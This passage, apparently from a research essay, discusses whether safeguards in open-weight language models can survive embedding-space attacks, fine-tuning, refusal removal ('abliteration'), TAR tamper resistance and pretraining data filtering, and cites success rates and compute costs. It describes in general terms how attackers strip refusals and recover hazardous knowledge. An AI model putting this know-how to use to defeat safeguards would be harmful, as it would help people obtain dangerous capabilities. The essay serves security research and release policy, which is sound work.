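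One way to rank models again is to limit the attacker, as researchers do when they test image classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that passing such a test was necessary but not sufficient for a classifier to be secure, and that the test gave researchers a common standard. Language models have no obvious equivalent, because any input that produces harmful text counts as an attack, "harmful" has no formal definition, and the attacker may also be free to retrain the model. Rando and colleagues consider the threat models in unlearning research overly strong because they require a defence to withstand anything that someone with the weights could do.

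They recommend that researchers say whether they are studying a real security problem or trying to advance the science, and that those trying to advance the science choose narrow, well-defined problems. They also present the opposing view, that researchers dropped artificial limits because real attackers don't follow them.

A cap on the size of the vectors seems arbitrary as a description of an attacker, who has no reason to respect it, but reasonable for comparing two defences. The embedding attack in Che and colleagues' study had such a cap, which may be part of why its results predicted those of the prompt attacks. If it had succeeded completely on all 65 models, its results would not have varied and so could not have correlated with anything. The cap would need to be set carefully, though, since Li and colleagues' attack pushed all four models above 70% while moving the vectors so little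 that they still decoded to the original prompt.

The other way is to leave the attacker unlimited and measure how much effort a successful attack takes. Hossain and colleagues take a step towards this by reporting each model's average score across malicious attacks as well as its worst. An attacker has to search longer to break a model that is vulnerable to only one attack in the suite than one that is vulnerable to all of them. They also exclude attacks that lower the model's score on a test of general ability by more than 10%, because a compliant model that has lost its useful abilities is not very dangerous.

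A more direct measure would be the computing time needed to get harmful answers to, say, half of the requests. Circuit breakers might do rather well on this test, since Schwinn and colleagues gave their universal attack many more optimisation steps against those models. But a real relative improvement may not matter for security. If a defence turns a two-minute attack into a 20-minute one, almost anyone who wants to carry it out will still be able to.

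## Whether safeguards in open-weight models can be enforced

Because a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, any safeguard has to hold up on their machines. Some researchers conclude from embedding-space attacks that it can't. Their argument goes like this:

1. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls its input vectors.
2. No safeguard added after pretraining (the main stage of training, on a huge body of text) survives that control.
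3. So developers can't enforce such safeguards after release.
4. So decisions about release shouldn't count on them.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since running a model means passing vectors to it. The claim that no such safeguard survives is much harder to establish, because experiments can only test one safeguard at a time. The claim looks strongest for refusal, where the 2024 attack broke every model that Schwinn and colleagues tried, including those with circuit breakers. It looks weaker for unlearning, because an attack can't recover knowledge that a model no longer has, and some unlearning methods leave much less knowledge behind than others.

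A safeguard that a determined attacker can remove shouldn't be relied on to stop that attacker, but it may still be useful. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that testers certify some safes as able to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful to buyers even though the safe can eventually be opened. Likewise, a removable safeguard might stop people who give up easily, or survive fine-tuning by people who never meant to damage it.

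### Whether easier methods make the attack redundant

The main objection is that embedding-space attacks add little, because anyone who downloads a model can also retrain or edit its weights, and simpler methods may be enough to bypass its safeguards.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) reported that simple methods without any training raised attack success rates against safeguarded models from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, October 2026) found that the 2024 embedding attack had an average success rate of 81% across six models, lower than three other methods that also need access to the model's internals.

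The October result supports the objection less than it seems to. It shows that one particular embedding attack isn't the strongest option, but it doesn't show that control of the input vectors adds little, because the method that ranked first also alters them.

The difference in compute is a better argument for the objection, though the evidence is mixed. In Che and colleagues' implementation, the embedding attack took 600 forward and 600 backward passes, while they put their fine-tuning attacks at 16 or fewer of each. However, the compute per pass varies with the amount of text, and the 2024 comparison on Llama 2 favoured the embedding attack. Both attacks take little enough compute that the difference doesn't matter much to a person with a suitable computer.

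The models people share point more clearly towards changes to the weights. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) surveyed Hugging Face, the main site for distributing open models, from January 2024 to early March 2026. It identified 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, by methods such as editing or retraining the weights. Other users had repackaged these into 8,164 compressed versions, many small enough to run on a home computer. After a tool that automated the editing came out in late 2025, production rose from about 89 original models a month to about 338.

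These copies also make the originals almost impossible to recall, because removing a model from Hugging Face doesn't remove the versions other people have already posted elsewhere. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious. The other 75% could have served legitimate or harmful purposes.

The survey doesn't measure how many people use embedding-space attacks, because it counted published models, and an attack that leaves the weights unchanged produces no new model to publish. Probably few people use them, since anyone who downloads an uncensored model can get an answer by typing an ordinary request, without optimising vectors.

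People who want an open-weight model with its refusals removed would rarely have to wait for someone to make one. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder* (2026), a study of methods for removing refusals, examined ten base models and found that other people had already published such versions of nine of them. The researchers then published their own versions of the tenth, which people can get by submitting a request that is approved automatically. They did not measure how well the existing versions of four of the nine worked, so some of the available versions may not work well.

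Embedding-space attacks add little practical danger for models with ordinary refusal training, because fine-tuning and simpler methods already remove those safeguards. This gives developers even less reason to rely on the safeguards after release. Embedding-space attacks would matter more if a developer found a way to make fine-tuning fail, because an attacker could then switch to a method that doesn't change the weights.

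### A defence against fine-tuning

The best-known attempt to make fine-tuning fail is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning, and then repeat three steps:

1. They fine-tune a copy of the model as an attacker would.
2. They measure how well the safeguard has held up in the attacked copy.
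3. They adjust the original model so that the safeguard will hold up better next time, while trying to preserve its other abilities.

In symbols, the training looks for weights θ that give the lowest value of

a × average of L_safeguard(attack(θ)) + b × L_ability(θ)

The first loss is low when the safeguard still works after the simulated attack. The second is low when the model still handles ordinary text well before any attack. The numbers a and b set the relative weight of the two losses.

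The choice of the first loss mattered a lot. Making the attacker's own loss as high as possible disrupted only the first few steps of the simulated attack, and the attacker soon recovered. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by training the attacked copy to stay uncertain about the next word, which eventually held the attacker back throughout the run.

After 26 fine-tuning attacks, a version of Llama 3 8B that had unlearned hazardous biology scored an average of 35.2% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 64.9% for RMU and 70.5% for the original model. The safeguard also lowered the model's score on general knowledge outside hazardous biology from 67.3% to 54.7%. It was much less effective at preserving refusals, with an average attack success rate of 63.9% after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5% for the standard model.

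TAR trains a model to withstand simulated fine-tuning attacks, which change its weights from θ to θ + Δθ. It does not train against embedding-space attacks, which leave the weights unchanged and change the input from x to x + δ. No term in TAR's formula refers to δ. Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that they considered only attackers who fine-tune, not those who work through the input.

That doesn't prove that an embedding-space attack would succeed. A defence can resist an attack that its designers never considered, and there is a little evidence that TAR does. Che and colleagues tried six tampering attacks on TAR, including an embedding attack. The most effective raised TAR's WMDP-Bio score from 28% to 36%, so the embedding attack can't have raised it above 36%.

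This result doesn't show whether a tamper-resistant model that still worked properly would withstand an attacker who controlled its vectors. Che and colleagues capped their embedding attack, so they didn't test TAR against the unlimited version. The TAR model also performed poorly before any attack. It scored 0.12 on MT-Bench, a test of written answers that they rescaled to run from 0 to 1, while the original Llama 3 scored 0.78. A model that struggles to write fluently provides little hazardous knowledge, but it isn't much use for anything else either.

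TAR also did worse against fine-tuning than its developers had reported. Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks on the published model five times each, using the original code but letting the order of the training examples vary at random. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. In the reruns, each attack's best run scored above 60%, close to Llama 3's score before unlearning.

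Other small changes had similar effects. The attacks worked more reliably with standard training software than with the custom code. Fine-tuning on biology text that TAR was supposed to leave alone also largely restored the forbidden knowledge, which suggests that the model had never lost it. With an earlier version of TAR, Qi and colleagues found an accuracy above 45% without any fine-tuning when they put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read the full answers instead of checking only the first letter.

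They suspect that TAR worked largely by making the first steps of fine-tuning unstable. The early updates were so large that they damaged the model, and attackers who kept those updates under control got past the defence. If they are right, the case for testing TAR with embedding-space attacks is stronger, because these attacks never update the weights and so wouldn't run into this obstacle. The comparison by Kuo and colleagues is weak evidence in the same direction. Their simple methods also got past TAR, though less often than they got past the other safeguard tested.

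The 36% in Che and colleagues' study and the 60% in Qi and colleagues' don't necessarily conflict, because Che and colleagues fine-tuned for at most 50 steps and Qi and colleagues for 1,000. The two teams may also have attacked different versions of TAR. The 36% is best read as the result of some short attacks, not as a limit on what an attacker could recover.

Hossain and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tested TAR to protect refusals. It lowered the worst harmfulness score after tampering by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, but accuracy on a demanding general test fell from about 45% to 18%, with about eight points of that loss due to answers in the wrong format. They also tested two defences against a much weaker fine-tuning attack, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. After they tuned the defences for this attack, one of them cut the harmfulness score after the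 attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model. Neither did much against the full-strength attack. So these defences may help against careless or half-hearted tampering, even if they can't stop a determined attacker.

### Leaving the knowledge out

All of these defences try to suppress something the model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop the model from learning it at all. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The stricter of their two filters discarded about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

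The models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as the earlier defences in the comparison. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, didn't restore the knowledge either, as would be expected if the models had never learned it.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested attacks on the models' internal activity at five depths, beginning at layer 0, which is at or next to the embeddings. The attacks were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, but not when the model had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. The researchers suspect that the attacks taught the models tricks for multiple-choice tests. That is plausible, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP-Bio test. It would also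 be another case of information injection, because the researchers optimised the attacks on other questions and answers, which could have introduced such tricks.

*Deep Ignorance* is consistent with the premise that no safeguard added after pretraining survives an attacker who controls the embedding vectors, because the data filtering it studies happens before or during pretraining. But it shows why the argument can't extend to every safeguard a developer builds into a model. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, so an attack only has to stop it from refusing. An attacker has to supply any knowledge that filtering has kept out of the model.

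There are good reasons not to treat filtering as a solution:

- The models were small, and the 10,000-step result comes from the people who developed the method. TAR also looked strong until other researchers tested it.
- Resisting 10,000 steps isn't as much as it sounds. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which someone could probably rent for around $100. A group with a serious plan could afford to go on for much longer, although it would also need suitable data.
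- Filtered models can still use information that someone gives them. When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract in front of a question about it, the filtered models answered well.

The last problem arises whenever someone connects a model to a search engine. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right document could often read it without a model's help. It's less clear what happens on a long task, where much of the work is knowing what to search for. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues said they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

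Filtering also suits some harms better than others. Writing a threatening message takes no specialist knowledge, so there is little to filter out. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. They leave open whether it can work where harmful and useful abilities overlap, as in computer security.

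Success may also depend on how a developer does the filtering. Several studies found that filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, but Casper and colleagues cite another in which one version was ineffective on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. They add that precise comparisons are difficult because developers often don't publish details such as how much data they filtered.

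### What developers test before release

An obvious way to test whether a safeguard could survive release is to try removing it first, but few developers report doing so. In their August 2026 review, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had published the results of adversarial fine-tuning before release. The review may have missed more recent cases, since an earlier version circulated in 2025. Developers may also run such tests without publishing them.

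The two readings of embedding-space attacks lead to much the same advice for a developer. If safeguards added after pretraining can't be enforced, the developer should assess the model without them, by removing the refusals and measuring what it can do, and release the weights only if the result is acceptable. If fine-tuning is the more practical danger, the developer should do the same but spend most of the effort on fine-tuning and edits to the weights.

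When a developer claims that a model resists tampering, someone who sees fine-tuning as the main threat might accept a good result against many fine-tuning attacks. Someone more concerned with downloaders' control of the embedding vectors would object that this result leaves out an attack every downloader can use. The second view seems right here, since testing an embedding attack as well takes little extra compute and TAR shows how narrowly a defence can be trained. Passing that test still wouldn't prove that the model was secure. And if a few steps of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, its failure against an embedding attack shouldn't distract from that weakness.

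A low rate of harmful answers from the unmodified model gives regulators very little evidence about the safety of an open-weight release. According to Qi and colleagues, 2024 guidance from NIST had begun to suggest durable safeguards as a possible way to manage the risks of open weights. Durable safeguards are a reasonable research aim, but making them a condition of release would be risky, because regulators could end up approving models based on defences like TAR, which looked durable until someone changed the random seed. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which modifications a safeguard is meant to withstand.

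Licences can forbid people to remove safeguards but can't prevent it. Developers may face some legal pressure, however. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that tort law already requires AI developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that developers could be liable for releasing a model that malicious users can easily modify. After several years of published attacks, a developer would have trouble arguing that the removal of its safeguards was unforeseeable.

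A developer that is unsure can also release a model in stages, starting with an API or a small group of users, and watch for problems before publishing the weights. This helps because publishing them can't be undone, as the International AI Safety Report warns in a passage that O'Brien and colleagues quote. Waiting has drawbacks, since open weights let outside researchers study a model and let people use it without depending on one company. But a developer that waits can still publish the weights later if the early stages go well.
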